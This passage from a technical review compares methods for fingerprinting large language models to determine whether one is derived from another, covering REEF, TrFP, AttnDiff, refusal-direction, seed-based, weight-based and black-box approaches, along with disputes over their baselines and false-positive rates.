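| Tang and colleagues, 14 models | Base and instruction-tuned versions of seven mostly newer models | Versions of the other six | Average 0.72 |
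| Tang and colleagues, 56 models | The same 14 models | Variants of the other six | Average 0.73 |

Every low score in the table comes from a comparison with Llama-2-7B, which is in none of Tang and colleagues' unrelated pairs. No pair of models appears in both sets of results, so both could be correct. Llama-2-7B may be less similar to other models than newer models are to one another. The original paper also reports that Llama-2-7B has low similarity to its successor, Llama-3-8B, and to OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which have the same architecture as Llama-2-7B but different training data.

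The choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though. The two teams also disagree about the pruned Sheared-LLaMA models, where they tested the same suspects against the same source. For five of the six, Tang and colleagues got much lower scores than the original study. Software that inflated every score therefore can't explain both disagreements.

The prompts could account for a difference of this size. The original paper's scores for FuseLLM imply a similarity of at least 0.60 between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B. Zhang, Xu and Zheng measured the same pair at 0.21 with prompts from TruthfulQA and 0.62 with prompts from SST2. Changing the prompts is therefore enough to move a score from one level to the other, though this doesn't show that anyone used the wrong prompts.

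Preprocessing could also explain the difference in scores. Zeng and colleagues rescaled each hidden dimension before computing CKA, which reduces the influence of a few dimensions with very large values. Neither Zhang, Liu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues mention rescaling when they describe the method. If only one team's code did it, the scores could differ considerably, but nobody has tested this.

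The teams' scores agree closely on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but this doesn't rule out differences in code as the cause of the disputed scores. When two sets of hidden states are nearly identical, almost any reasonable preprocessing will give a score near 1. Differences in code are much more likely to affect middling scores, like the ones in dispute.

REEF also did little to separate related models from unrelated ones in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025). That study compared Llama-3.2-3B with a fine-tuned version of itself, with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B, and the three sets of scores looked much the same. The paper attributes this to safetensors, a common file format for model weights. This explanation is hard to accept, because a file format only stores the weights, and a model should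 compute the same hidden states whichever format they came from, unless the software loaded them incorrectly.

Results conflict for the fingerprint in *AttnDiff* (2026) as they do for REEF. The fingerprint applies CKA to features of a model's attention patterns. *AttnDiff* reports an average of 0.16 for eight unrelated models, but when Tang and colleagues re-ran the method, unrelated pairs averaged 0.75. As with REEF, the two tests used different pools of models. For both methods, the low figure comes from the people who proposed the method and the high one from people proposing a rival, so both sides have an interest in the result.

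To narrow down the cause, researchers could measure the similarity of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with Tang and colleagues' code and prompts, and that of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the original code and prompts. If each pair kept roughly its earlier score, the choice of models would be responsible for the difference, whereas if the scores changed with the code and prompts, those would be responsible. Until someone makes these measurements, neither 0.24 nor 0.73 is a safe baseline for a new case.

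### Testing against other models instead of chance

The permutation test can reject only the hypothesis that Gröger and colleagues call "no relationship", which nobody in an origin dispute believes about two language models. The test would almost certainly reject that hypothesis even for the models with random weights, since their average debiased score was 0.46 and shuffled prompts should give a score near zero. A p-value of 0.005 would therefore be compatible with independent training.

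The hypothesis to reject is that the suspect is an ordinary, independently trained language model. To test it, the examiner replaces the shuffled prompts with a reference group of *m* models known to be unrelated to the source. The examiner scores each of them against the source, using the same prompts, layers and code as for the suspect. If *s* is the suspect's score, then

p = (1 + number of reference models scoring at least *s*) / (*m* + 1)

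This is the same formula as in the permutation test, but here it tests for shared origin rather than any resemblance. It assumes that, if the suspect is independent, nothing distinguishes it from the reference models beforehand. Small English-language models from 2022 would not meet this condition as references for a large multilingual suspect from 2026.

The reference models should therefore match the suspect in several respects:

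- **Size.** Width affects uncorrected scores, and more capable models may resemble one another more.
- **Release date.** Models from the same period are likely to have learned from similar collections of web text.
- **Training data.** A coding model needs other coding models for comparison, and a Chinese-language model needs other Chinese-language models.
- **Architecture.** OpenLLaMA and Amber make good controls for a Llama model because they share its design but not its weights.

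The most valuable reference models are the ones most likely to produce a false match. These include separately trained models from the source's developer and models trained from scratch on the same data as the source. If the suspect scores well above even these, ordinary resemblance is a poor explanation. Few such models exist for most sources, and developers often do not publish their training data, so the available reference models will usually match the source only partly. The examiner should then report the remaining differences.

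Investigators also have to check that the reference models are unrelated to the source. A reference model with an undisclosed connection to the source would score high and raise the threshold, which could hide a true descendant. Zeng and colleagues checked all 22 of their parent-child relationships against public evidence and graded the evidence for each, with 15 in the best grade, six in the next and one in the lowest. Claims that models are unrelated should be checked in the same way, and comparing the models' weights can help confirm them.

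### How many reference models

With this formula, the number of reference models limits how strong the evidence can be. Zhang, Xu and Zheng scored seven unrelated models against Llama-2-7B, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 reference models. An examiner can get a smaller p-value from fewer models by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but the result then depends on the curve's shape in a range with no observations.

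Counting pairs exaggerates the amount of evidence. Tang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs all come from seven families, which can be paired in only 21 ways. If Qwen2.5-7B happens to resemble Llama-3.1-8B, their fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions will probably resemble one another too, so one coincidence appears in the results dozens of times. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole suspects instead of individual pairs when they calculate uncertainty. As a further check, they resample whole families, although they have only six.

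Small tests can also overstate a method's accuracy. The weight-based fingerprint that He and colleagues developed perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in their set of 29. With the same settings on a larger set of 120 pairs, it detected only 43% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that set had only 90 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a 1% rate properly. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent unrelated pairs with no false alarms.

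The examiner should choose the threshold on one set of families and measure its error rates on others. Otherwise the threshold will fit chance features of the test set. Zhang, Xu and Zheng, for instance, justify their method's threshold partly by its accuracy on LeafBench, then report accuracy on the same benchmark at that threshold. The effect is probably small here, because accuracy stayed above 99% over a range of nearby thresholds.

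### One parent among a thousand candidates

Even an accurate false positive rate is easy to misread without knowing how many models the examiner has compared. Suppose an examiner compares a suspect model with a registry of 1,000 possible parents, exactly one of which is the real parent. Suppose also that REEF performs as it did on LeafBench, where it detected 62.7% of true relationships and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs.

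There are 999 wrong candidates, and 1% of them is about 10 false alarms. The real parent contributes 0.627 flags on average. The chance that any given flagged model is the parent is therefore

0.627 / (0.627 + 999 × 0.01) = 0.627 / 10.617 = 0.059

or about 6%. The test has a false positive rate of only 1%, and yet about 94% of the models it flags are innocent. The result depends strongly on the length of the list:

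| Candidates | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged model is the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 0.6% |

For a flagged model in the registry of 1,000 to have a 95% probability of being the parent, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 30,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 90,000 independent comparisons without a false positive. He et al. list accidental matches in large registries among the problems that need further study.

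The example treats false alarms as independent, but a real registry contains many versions of the same popular models. If the suspect happens to resemble one base model, it will probably match that model's fine-tuned versions too. An examiner might then see no false alarms in one case and 200 in the next, even though the average is 10. Two hundred matches from one family look like overwhelming evidence, but they may all reflect the same coincidence. The real parent's relatives will also score high, and they are related to the suspect without being its parent.

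Other evidence can shorten the list of candidate parents before anyone computes a similarity score. A parent must be older than its descendant, and a suspect with an unusual tokenizer probably got it from another model. But the remaining candidates will resemble the suspect more closely than average, so the false positive rate among them may be higher than the 1% measured on a general benchmark.

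Prior evidence against a particular model makes a match much more likely to be correct. If leaked emails or matching configuration files already put the probability that the suspect derives from a certain source at 50%, a flag from REEF at these error rates raises it to about 98%. If the same flag comes from a blind search through 1,000 models, the probability is only 6%. An examiner who reports a match should therefore say how many models the search covered and why this one was suspected.

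A negative result is much weaker evidence. At this threshold REEF misses 37% of true relationships, so if the probability that two models are related was 50% before the test, it is still about 27% after REEF fails to flag them.

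## Fingerprints designed to reduce false matches

Unrelated models can arrange their representations of prompts similarly at a given layer, so REEF sometimes wrongly identifies them as related. Newer fingerprints compare more specific properties. TrFP compares how much each layer changes the hidden state, and AttnDiff compares how attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes. Other methods look for a shared direction associated with refusing harmful requests, or for traces of the initial random weights. An examiner with access to both models' weights can also compare the weights directly, without using prompts.

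### How TrFP follows a prompt through the layers

Tang and colleagues proposed TrFP because two models can arrive at similar representations even if their layers change the hidden state in different ways. Each layer's change depends on that layer's weights. A derived model inherits most of its weights from its parent, so its layers should make roughly the same changes as the parent's, unlike those of a separately trained model.

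The examiner runs 200 prompts through each model and saves the last token's hidden state after every layer. For a single prompt, write *h*₀ for the vector that enters the first layer and *h*ₗ for the vector after *l* layers. The next layer changes the vector by

*d*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ

The coordinates of *d*ₗ have no counterpart in another model, so TrFP keeps only lengths. It describes each step with three numbers:

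ρₗ = ‖*d*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, with δ₀ = 0

*e*ₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀‖

Here ρ is the length of a layer's change to the hidden state divided by the length of the hidden state before that change, δ is the change in ρ since the previous layer, and *e* is the hidden state's distance from its starting point. Suppose a two-dimensional hidden state goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and then to (6, 0). The first step has length 5 and starts from a vector of length 5, so ρ is 1. The second has length 8 and starts from a vector of length 10, so ρ is 0.8 and δ is −0.2. But *e* is 5 after each step, because the second step partly undoes the first. Reordering or rotating the dimensions leaves all three numbers unchanged.

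TrFP normalizes the three descriptors before comparing them, because *e* is on a different scale from the other two and most prompts behave alike at a given layer. It subtracts each descriptor's average over all prompts at that layer, then divides by the descriptor's typical spread over all layers and prompts. The result shows whether a prompt moved the hidden state more or less than other prompts did. For Llama-2-7B, the fingerprint has 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers and takes up 0.07 MiB, compared with about 3 MiB for REEF's.

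To compare two models, the examiner pairs their layers by relative depth. If *a*ₖᵢ and *b*ₖᵢ are the three-number descriptions of prompt *i* at the *k*th of *m* paired positions, the similarity over *N* prompts is

*S* = (1 / (*mN*)) Σₖ Σᵢ cos(*a*ₖᵢ, *b*ₖᵢ)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It should be near 0 if the prompts that cause unusually large changes in one model don't tend to do so in the other.

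### The test on 56 models

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on the 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, all of which REEF had flagged as related. The models came from seven families, with eight from each, and included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. The researchers also ran REEF and four other methods on the same models. Two of those four, PCS and ICS, are the weight-based scores from HuRef. A third, CREF, is an earlier method from the same lead researcher that compares responses along directions representing chosen concepts.

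| Method | What it compares | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs | Related pairs at 0.5 or above | Unrelated pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Hidden states at one layer | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses along concept directions | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
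| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

PCS could not read the quantized files, so its figures cover 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

TrFP was the only method to classify every pair correctly. The researchers did not tune the threshold of 0.5 to this test, but it suits some methods much better than others. AttnDiff's related pairs scored 0.988 on average, so a threshold of 0.9 might have removed many of its false matches. ICS missed six related pairs, but its unrelated pairs scored almost zero on average, so a lower threshold might have caught some of those six. The comparison does not include AUC, which would have avoided this problem.

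The absence of false matches among the 672 pairs is weak evidence for that sample size, because the pairs cover only 21 pairings of model families. Even if those 21 pairings were independent, finding no false matches would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of 13%. The test also left out the hardest kind of unrelated pair, two models with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations.

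In a separate test on models derived from Llama-2-7B, TrFP scored six fine-tuned models at 0.9993 or higher and five of the six Sheared-LLaMA models between 0.88 and 0.91. The sixth, the 2.7B model tuned on ShareGPT, scored 0.9996. REEF's score for that model made the same unexplained jump, so TrFP's high score should not count in its favour either. EvoLLM-JP-7B scored about 0.80 or 0.81 against each of the three models merged to make it.

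The researchers also tried every combination of the three descriptors. Using ρ alone, they identified 96 of the 98 related pairs with no false matches. Using *e* alone, they identified 94 but wrongly matched 46 unrelated pairs. Using δ alone, they identified 91, and the average score for pruned models was only 0.31. Combining ρ and *e* was enough to classify every pair correctly. Adding δ raised the average score for pruned models from 0.885 to 0.912 and for merged models from 0.767 to 0.806. Since δ is calculated entirely from ρ, it only changes the weight given to existing information.

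TrFP also seems less sensitive than REEF to the choice of prompts. On each of five datasets, Qwen2.5-14B scored much higher with its instruction-tuned version than with six unrelated models, but this test included only one pair of related models.

### AttnDiff and the effect of changing one word

In the attention step, a layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each produces a table of how much every token draws on the tokens before it. *AttnDiff* compares how these tables change when a prompt's meaning flips.

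The examiner prepares 60 pairs of prompts, ten each from code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. The prompts in a pair differ by one word, such as "never" and "always" in a statement about whether parallel lines meet. If their token counts differ, the examiner averages each head's two tables down to the same size. The examiner then subtracts the original prompt's table from the edited prompt's table and records the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of its main patterns. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of prompts yields 3,072 numbers. These numbers form one row of a 60-row table for the model, and the examiner uses CKA to compare two models' tables.

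Subtraction removes much of what models have in common when they process the same sentence. Using the original prompts alone, AttnDiff gave Llemma-7B a score of 0.29 and CodeLlama-7B a score of 0.51 with their parent, Llama-2-7B. With subtraction, both scored about 0.99, while the average for eight unrelated models fell from 0.37 to 0.16.

The paper's headline result is a similarity above 0.98 for derived models and below 0.22 for unrelated families, though its detailed results include 0.23 for Llama-3-8B. Tang and colleagues found a far higher average for unrelated models when they ran the method. The two tests differed in several ways:

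| | *AttnDiff* | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source models | Llama-2-7B | 14 models from seven mostly newer families |
| Unrelated comparisons | Eight models, including MPT-7B, Yi-6B and four Qwen2.5 models | 672 pairs, none involving Llama-2-7B |
| Prompts | 60 pairs prepared by the method's developers | 60 pairs prepared by Tang and colleagues |
| Average score | 0.165 | 0.751 |

The choice of models may explain part of the gap, but results in the original paper suggest that it does not explain all of it. The paper gives FuseLLM-7B a score of 0.9962 with Llama-2-7B and 0.7851 with MPT-7B. These scores are cosines of angles of about 5 and 38 degrees, so the angle between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B can be at most about 43 degrees, and their score must be at least about 0.73. But elsewhere the paper gives this pair a score of 0.2193. The three reported scores therefore cannot all come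 from the same prompts and settings. The implied minimum of 0.73 is close to the average that Tang and colleagues found.

AttnDiff's own larger test, on 36 related and 33 unrelated models, was also less clear-cut than its headline result. The precision reported at a threshold of 0.25 implies that eight unrelated models were falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the method missed eight of the 36 related models.

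### The direction of refusal

Chat models usually learn to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that this behaviour depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden space. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses that direction to recognise related models.

They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and average the last token's hidden state over each group. The refusal direction at layer *l* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

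*r*ₗ = (μₗ(harmful) − μₗ(harmless)) / ‖μₗ(harmful) − μₗ(harmless)‖

They average these directions over the middle 90% of layers and scale the result to length 1 again. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their final vectors. About 500 prompts give nearly the same vector as the full set.

In the main experiment, the method used a shortened fingerprint and assigned all 76 derived models to the correct base family out of six. Average cosine similarity with the parent was 0.97 to 0.99 for quantized models, 0.68 to 0.93 for fine-tuned models and 0.67 to 0.79 for merged models. Among eight unrelated models, the similarity of every pair was within 0.031 of zero.

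Unrelated models would score low even if they refused requests in the same way. Separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so comparing their refusal directions is like comparing two random directions, which in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. The cosine detects a shared coordinate system, as did the classifier that REEF's developers tried first, and it fails on reordered or narrower models for the same reasons.

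Pruning can weaken the match even when the model keeps its full width. SparseLlama, a pruned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.29 to 0.34 when compared with five other models from the same family. Two models altered to stop refusing requests scored 0.47 and 0.50, still far above the scores of unrelated models. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could alert an auditor to tampering with safety training. In a comparison on 48 models, HuRef and REEF also identified the right family every time, so the method has no demonstrated advantage over them as a test of descent.

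### Traces of the random starting weights

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from the same random weights. They gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens, and about 20% of the vocabulary accounted for 80% of its predictions. The most frequently predicted tokens depended on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Training overwrites most of this pattern. The correlation between a model's token biases before and after training was only about 0.006, but still above chance.

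To detect such a weak trace, the examiner combines many measurements:

1. Feed both models the same random vectors in place of text.
2. Find the output positions with the lowest average values in each model, and keep those on both lists. The outputs can be token scores or the final hidden state.
3. For each position, correlate the two models' outputs across all the inputs, using ranks.
4. Test whether these correlations are higher than those between two sets of random numbers.

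A p-value below 0.01 counts as a sign of shared descent.

Tong and colleagues trained four small Llama-style models from different seeds on the same text in the same order. Comparing each trained model with its own starting weights gave p-values between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.007, while comparing it with a different model's starting weights gave p-values of at least 0.035. The TrFP test did not include this hard case, in which models share training data but not starting weights. However, the result comes from only four small models.

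REEF can fail when a model is trained further on different data. Tong and colleagues took a model trained on web text and trained it further on computer code, then did the same with a model from another seed. REEF gave the original model a similarity score of 0.557 with its descendant and 0.580 with the unrelated model. SeedPrints identified the descendant with a p-value near zero and gave the unrelated model p-values between 0.48 and 0.83.

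The signal fades with further training. Among models derived from Llama-2-7B, p-values were below 10⁻⁴⁰ after up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training, but were 0.0005 after 48 billion and 0.002 after 500 billion (CodeLlama). Much more training could raise a true descendant's p-value above the 0.01 threshold.

These p-values use random numbers as the baseline, so a low value rules out only chance, as in the test with shuffled prompts. SeedPrints also did well against real unrelated models, with an AUC of 0.992 on 58 models from LeafBench. The method assumes both models use the same coordinates, so changing the number or order of hidden dimensions should interfere with it.

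### Comparing the weights directly

PCS, one of HuRef's two ways to compare weights, joins all of a model's weights into one long vector and computes its cosine with another model's vector. The method is simple, but it requires corresponding weights to be in the same positions in both vectors. When Tang and colleagues reordered the internal dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, its PCS with the original fell to 0.04, even though the model behaved as before.

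ICS avoids this by comparing products of weight matrices in which any reordering cancels out. For example, let *E* hold the input vectors of selected tokens, and let *Q* and *K* be two of the matrices that a layer uses to compute attention. Reordering the hidden dimensions with a permutation matrix *P* turns *E* into *EP*, *Q* into *P*ᵀ*Q* and *K* into *P*ᵀ*K*. Because *PP*ᵀ is the identity matrix,

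(*EP*)(*P*ᵀ*Q*)(*P*ᵀ*K*)ᵀ(*EP*)ᵀ = *EQK*ᵀ*E*ᵀ

ICS stayed at 1.0000 in the reordering test. It is less reliable after long retraining, though three teams disagree about how much less. The table gives their ICS scores between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it.

| Model | Further training | *AttnDiff* | Tong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
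| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.731 | Not tested | 0.463 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.018 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.510 | Not tested | 0.016 |

The choice of tokens may be one reason, since ICS uses only some of them and further training changes some tokens' vectors more than others. Scores for unrelated models also differ. They averaged 0.003 in the TrFP comparison, but AttnDiff's precision figures imply that 27 of its 33 unrelated models scored at least 0.10. An ICS threshold from one paper is therefore not safe to use with another team's code.

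Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, developed a method meant to survive both reordering and heavy retraining. Several of them also worked on HuRef, and they presented AWM at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their analysis shows that the usual design of a language model permits only certain disguises. Someone can reorder the hidden dimensions, flip their signs or rescale them all together, and can apply certain rotations to the attention matrices, but most other changes would alter the model's behaviour. AWM undoes or ignores the permitted changes as follows:

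1. Take the input vectors of all tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Compute the cosine between every column of one table and every column of the other.
3. Match the columns one to one so that the total size of the cosines is as large as possible. The sign of each matched cosine shows whether that dimension was flipped.
4. Apply the matching to the *Q* and *K* matrices of each layer.
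5. Compare the matrices with debiased CKA, which ignores the remaining rotations, and average the absolute scores over all layers.

If the models have different numbers of layers, the same matching technique pairs their layers. The whole calculation takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

The test used 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and upcycling, which expands a model into several specialised parts. The 90 unrelated pairs came from ten 7-billion-parameter and ten 13-billion-parameter models. AWM ranked every related pair above every unrelated one, for an AUC of 1.000. ICS had an AUC of 0.957, PCS 0.860 and REEF 0.778.

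Unrelated models averaged below 0.5% similarity, and the highest score was 1.5%. Most related pairs scored far higher, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model pruned from Llama-3-8B had a similarity of only about 4%, calculated from the reported separation. The two groups do not overlap, but a seemingly cautious threshold, such as 10%, would have missed this model. Ninety unrelated pairs are also too few to establish a false positive rate below about 3%, and they are drawn from only 20 models.

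*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a separate group from REEF's) describes another weight-based method, which does not require matching columns. It summarises each weight matrix as one number that measures how quickly the matrix's largest eigenvalues decrease. Reordering, rotating or rescaling the matrix does not change this number. The method then checks whether the number rises and falls through the layers in the same way in both models. Because it reduces each matrix's millions of weights to a single value, it is better suited to sorting large collections of models than to settling a dispute over one pair.

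### When to use the weights

An auditor who has both models' weights should start by comparing those. Separately trained models may learn similar representations, but their weights show almost no resemblance, so a high similarity score between weights is much stronger evidence of descent. A weight comparison also doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, and it avoids mistaking a model trained to imitate another's hidden states for one descended from it.

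PCS is enough to identify a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model. Three Llama-2-7B descendants with up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training scored at least 0.998. CodeLlama and Llemma still scored above 0.5 after 500 billion tokens or more, while unrelated pairs averaged 0.034. But PCS fails after structured pruning, where the Sheared-LLaMA models scored between 0.02 and 0.03, no higher than unrelated models.

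ICS, by contrast, misses many derived models. In Tang and colleagues' measurements, the Sheared-LLaMA models scored 0.29 to 0.57. A threshold of 0.5 would miss most of them, although they scored far above unrelated models. CodeLlama and Llemma scored below 0.02, too low to stand out from unrelated models. In the AWM test, at a nominal 1% false positive rate, ICS found only half of the models that had undergone long further training. Its score for Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, was indistinguishable from those of unrelated models.

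The two scores are therefore worth running together. AWM is the better choice if the suspect is a different size or may have had extensive retraining, but it needs enough shared vocabulary to match the columns. Low scores on all three should not end the examination, because heavy pruning may have left too little of the original weights to compare. The auditor can then run TrFP and AttnDiff, which gave high scores to every Sheared-LLaMA model. These two methods are also the main option if the auditor has only hidden states or attention tables.

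### Which results other teams have reproduced

Most of these papers test rival methods on a collection of models that the authors chose, and the results vary with the collection. Three of the papers give AUCs for both REEF and ICS:

| Test | Models or pairs | REEF | ICS | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttnDiff* | 36 related and 33 unrelated models | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Tong and colleagues | 696 pairs from LeafBench | 0.914 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
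| *AWM* | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs | 0.778 | 0.957 | 1.000 |

REEF's results range from almost perfect in one test to mediocre in another. Tong and colleagues tested their method on an existing benchmark, which gave them less room to choose favourable cases. ICS scored slightly higher than their method, as did a simpler one that compares how widely the attention weights vary in each layer.

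HuRef has the strongest outside support. Teams promoting competing methods have found that its ICS metric ranks related pairs well, though they disagree about the exact scores. Tang and colleagues reproduced AttnDiff's high scores for derived models, including at least 0.99 for all six Sheared-LLaMA models, but not its low scores for unrelated models. The results described here for TrFP, AWM, SeedPrints and refusal directions come from the teams that proposed those methods.

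The REEF scores that the AttnDiff paper reports for the Sheared-LLaMA, EvoLLM and FuseLLM models match those in the original REEF paper to four decimal places, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The AWM test appears to include a new run of REEF, which helps explain the dispute over REEF's baseline. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 with Mistral-7B and 0.37 with MPT-7B, while Mistral-7B and MPT-7B scored 0.83 with each other. Scores for unrelated pairs therefore depend heavily on the models, and Llama-2-7B gets unusually low scores with many other models. But the same run gave Llama-2-7B and the separately trained OpenLLaMA a score of about 0.95, whereas the original paper had reported low similarity between them.

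## Naming the exact model, with and without access to its internals

An examiner who knows that a suspect model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family may still not know which Qwen2.5 model it is or was built from. The 7-billion-parameter version alone comes as a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a coding model, a mathematics model and several quantized copies. Identifying the exact model is even harder when the suspect runs behind a service that hides its internals.

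### Why the family is easier than the checkpoint

In the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026 with their own method, BReF, REEF separated related models from those of other families with an AUC of 0.968, but it ranked the right parent first for only 15 of 22 suspects.

The AUC compares the parent only with unrelated models, which usually score much lower. To rank first, the parent must also outscore the suspect's siblings, grandparents and descendants. If one sibling scores 0.001 higher than the parent, the parent drops to second place, but this AUC doesn't change.

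The benchmark covers 34 checkpoints and 411 pairs of a suspect and a candidate parent. Zeng and colleagues count 43 of these pairs as a suspect and a relative other than its parent, so each suspect had only about two such relatives among its candidates. A method that always recognised the right family and then guessed among its members would name the right parent for about seven suspects.

A method can also rank the parent first for every suspect even though no single threshold separates parents from siblings, because scores are higher for some suspects than for others.

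### Six methods on the same suspects

Zeng and colleagues ran six methods on the same 22 suspects. LLMmap sends eight fixed queries and uses a trained network to turn the replies into a fingerprint. ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, replaces words in a prompt and estimates how the meaning of the reply shifts. Model Equality Testing compares samples of text. Answer agreement, a simple baseline, counts how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions.

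| Method | What the examiner must see | Collected from each model | Right parent first | Right parent in top three | AUC against other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text | 8 replies | 5 of 22 | 11 of 22 | 0.703 |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 200 replies | 7 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 0.714 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 replies | 14 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 0.779 |
| Answer agreement | Chosen option | 12,623 choices | 14 of 22 | 16 of 22 | 0.857 |
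| REEF | Hidden states | 200 prompts | 15 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 0.968 |
| BReF | Probabilities of four options | 13,594 prompts | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 1.000 |

More access to a suspect model helped much more with recognising its family than with naming its parent. REEF was far better than the text-only methods at recognising the family. But it correctly named the parent of only one more suspect than Model Equality Testing, and BReF did better than REEF at this without using hidden states.

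The comparison is uneven. BReF used 68 times as many prompts as REEF. LLMmap recognises model versions and Model Equality Testing checks whether two sources are the same, but neither was designed to find parent models. ZeroPrint used only two original prompts, both about programming, and four altered versions of each.

ZeroPrint's weak result is still a little surprising, because *Reading Between the Lines* gives a theoretical reason to expect better. A network's nonlinear functions compress information about its weights before that information reaches the output. The paper proves, for a single artificial neuron and under some approximations, that the output's slope with respect to the input carries more information about the weight than the output does. But ZeroPrint can only estimate that slope from randomly sampled text, which adds a lot of noise.

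### How BReF works

BReF also measures how a model reacts to small edits, but it does so using probabilities. Its 971 multiple-choice questions each have four options, and the method doesn't require the correct answers. Each question appears once in its original form and once with each of 13 edits, such as an extra space at the start, "select" in place of "choose", or option labels in parentheses.

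For each edit and each option, BReF records the change in the logarithm of the option's probability:

*r* = ln *p*(after the edit) − ln *p*(before the edit)

Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and an edit changes them to 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. The four values of *r* are then 0.18, −0.22, −0.22 and −0.22. The model's answer is still A, so answer agreement would show no change.

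With 13 edits and four options, each question yields a vector of 52 numbers. To compare two models, BReF takes these steps:

1. Compute the length of each question's vector in both models, *e*₁ and *e*₂.
2. Keep the 25 questions with the largest √(*e*₁*e*₂), which are those to which both models react strongly.
3. Join each model's 25 vectors into one long vector, *R*₁ or *R*₂.
4. Compute the similarity *S* = ½(1 + cos(*R*₁, *R*₂)), which runs from 0 to 1.

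The second step uses only the size of the reactions, so it doesn't favour questions on which the models react in the same way.

The average score was 0.967 for true parents, 0.787 for other relatives and 0.532 for models from different families. The AUC for distinguishing parents from models in other families was 1.000, but for distinguishing them from relatives it was 0.897, so a fixed threshold would misclassify some relatives as parents even though every parent ranked first.

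The direction of the reactions matters most. When Zeng and colleagues compared only how strongly the models reacted to the same 25 questions, they ranked the right parent first for 14 suspects. Using only the unedited probabilities, they ranked it first for 17 or 18, depending on whether they took logarithms.

The perfect score depends on the settings, however. BReF ranked the true parent first in 21 of 22 cases with 20 questions instead of 25, in 20 cases with 30 questions, and in 19 with 100. Rearranging the answer options in three different ways gave 20, 18 and 20, and all the new errors were in the Qwen family, which had the most suspects. A realistic expectation for a new set of suspects is about 18 to 21 out of 22. The test also left out merged models with several parents. BReF needs the probabilities of all four answer options, which many services do not provide.

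### Answers as a substitute for hidden states

If a service returns only text, an examiner can build a table that resembles a table of hidden states. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, send the same *m* questions to every model and collect *r* answers to each. A separate text-embedding model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors for each question gives a table *X̄* with one row per question. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

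*D*ᵢⱼ = (1/*m*) ‖*X̄*ᵢ − *X̄*ⱼ‖

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique for turning a table of distances into a map, then assigns each model a point. This map is called the data kernel perspective space.

The same embedding model produces all the vectors, so the examiner can subtract these tables directly, which isn't possible with tables of hidden states. This requires no rotation, CKA or matching of layers, but it loses any information that the text or the embedding model leaves out.

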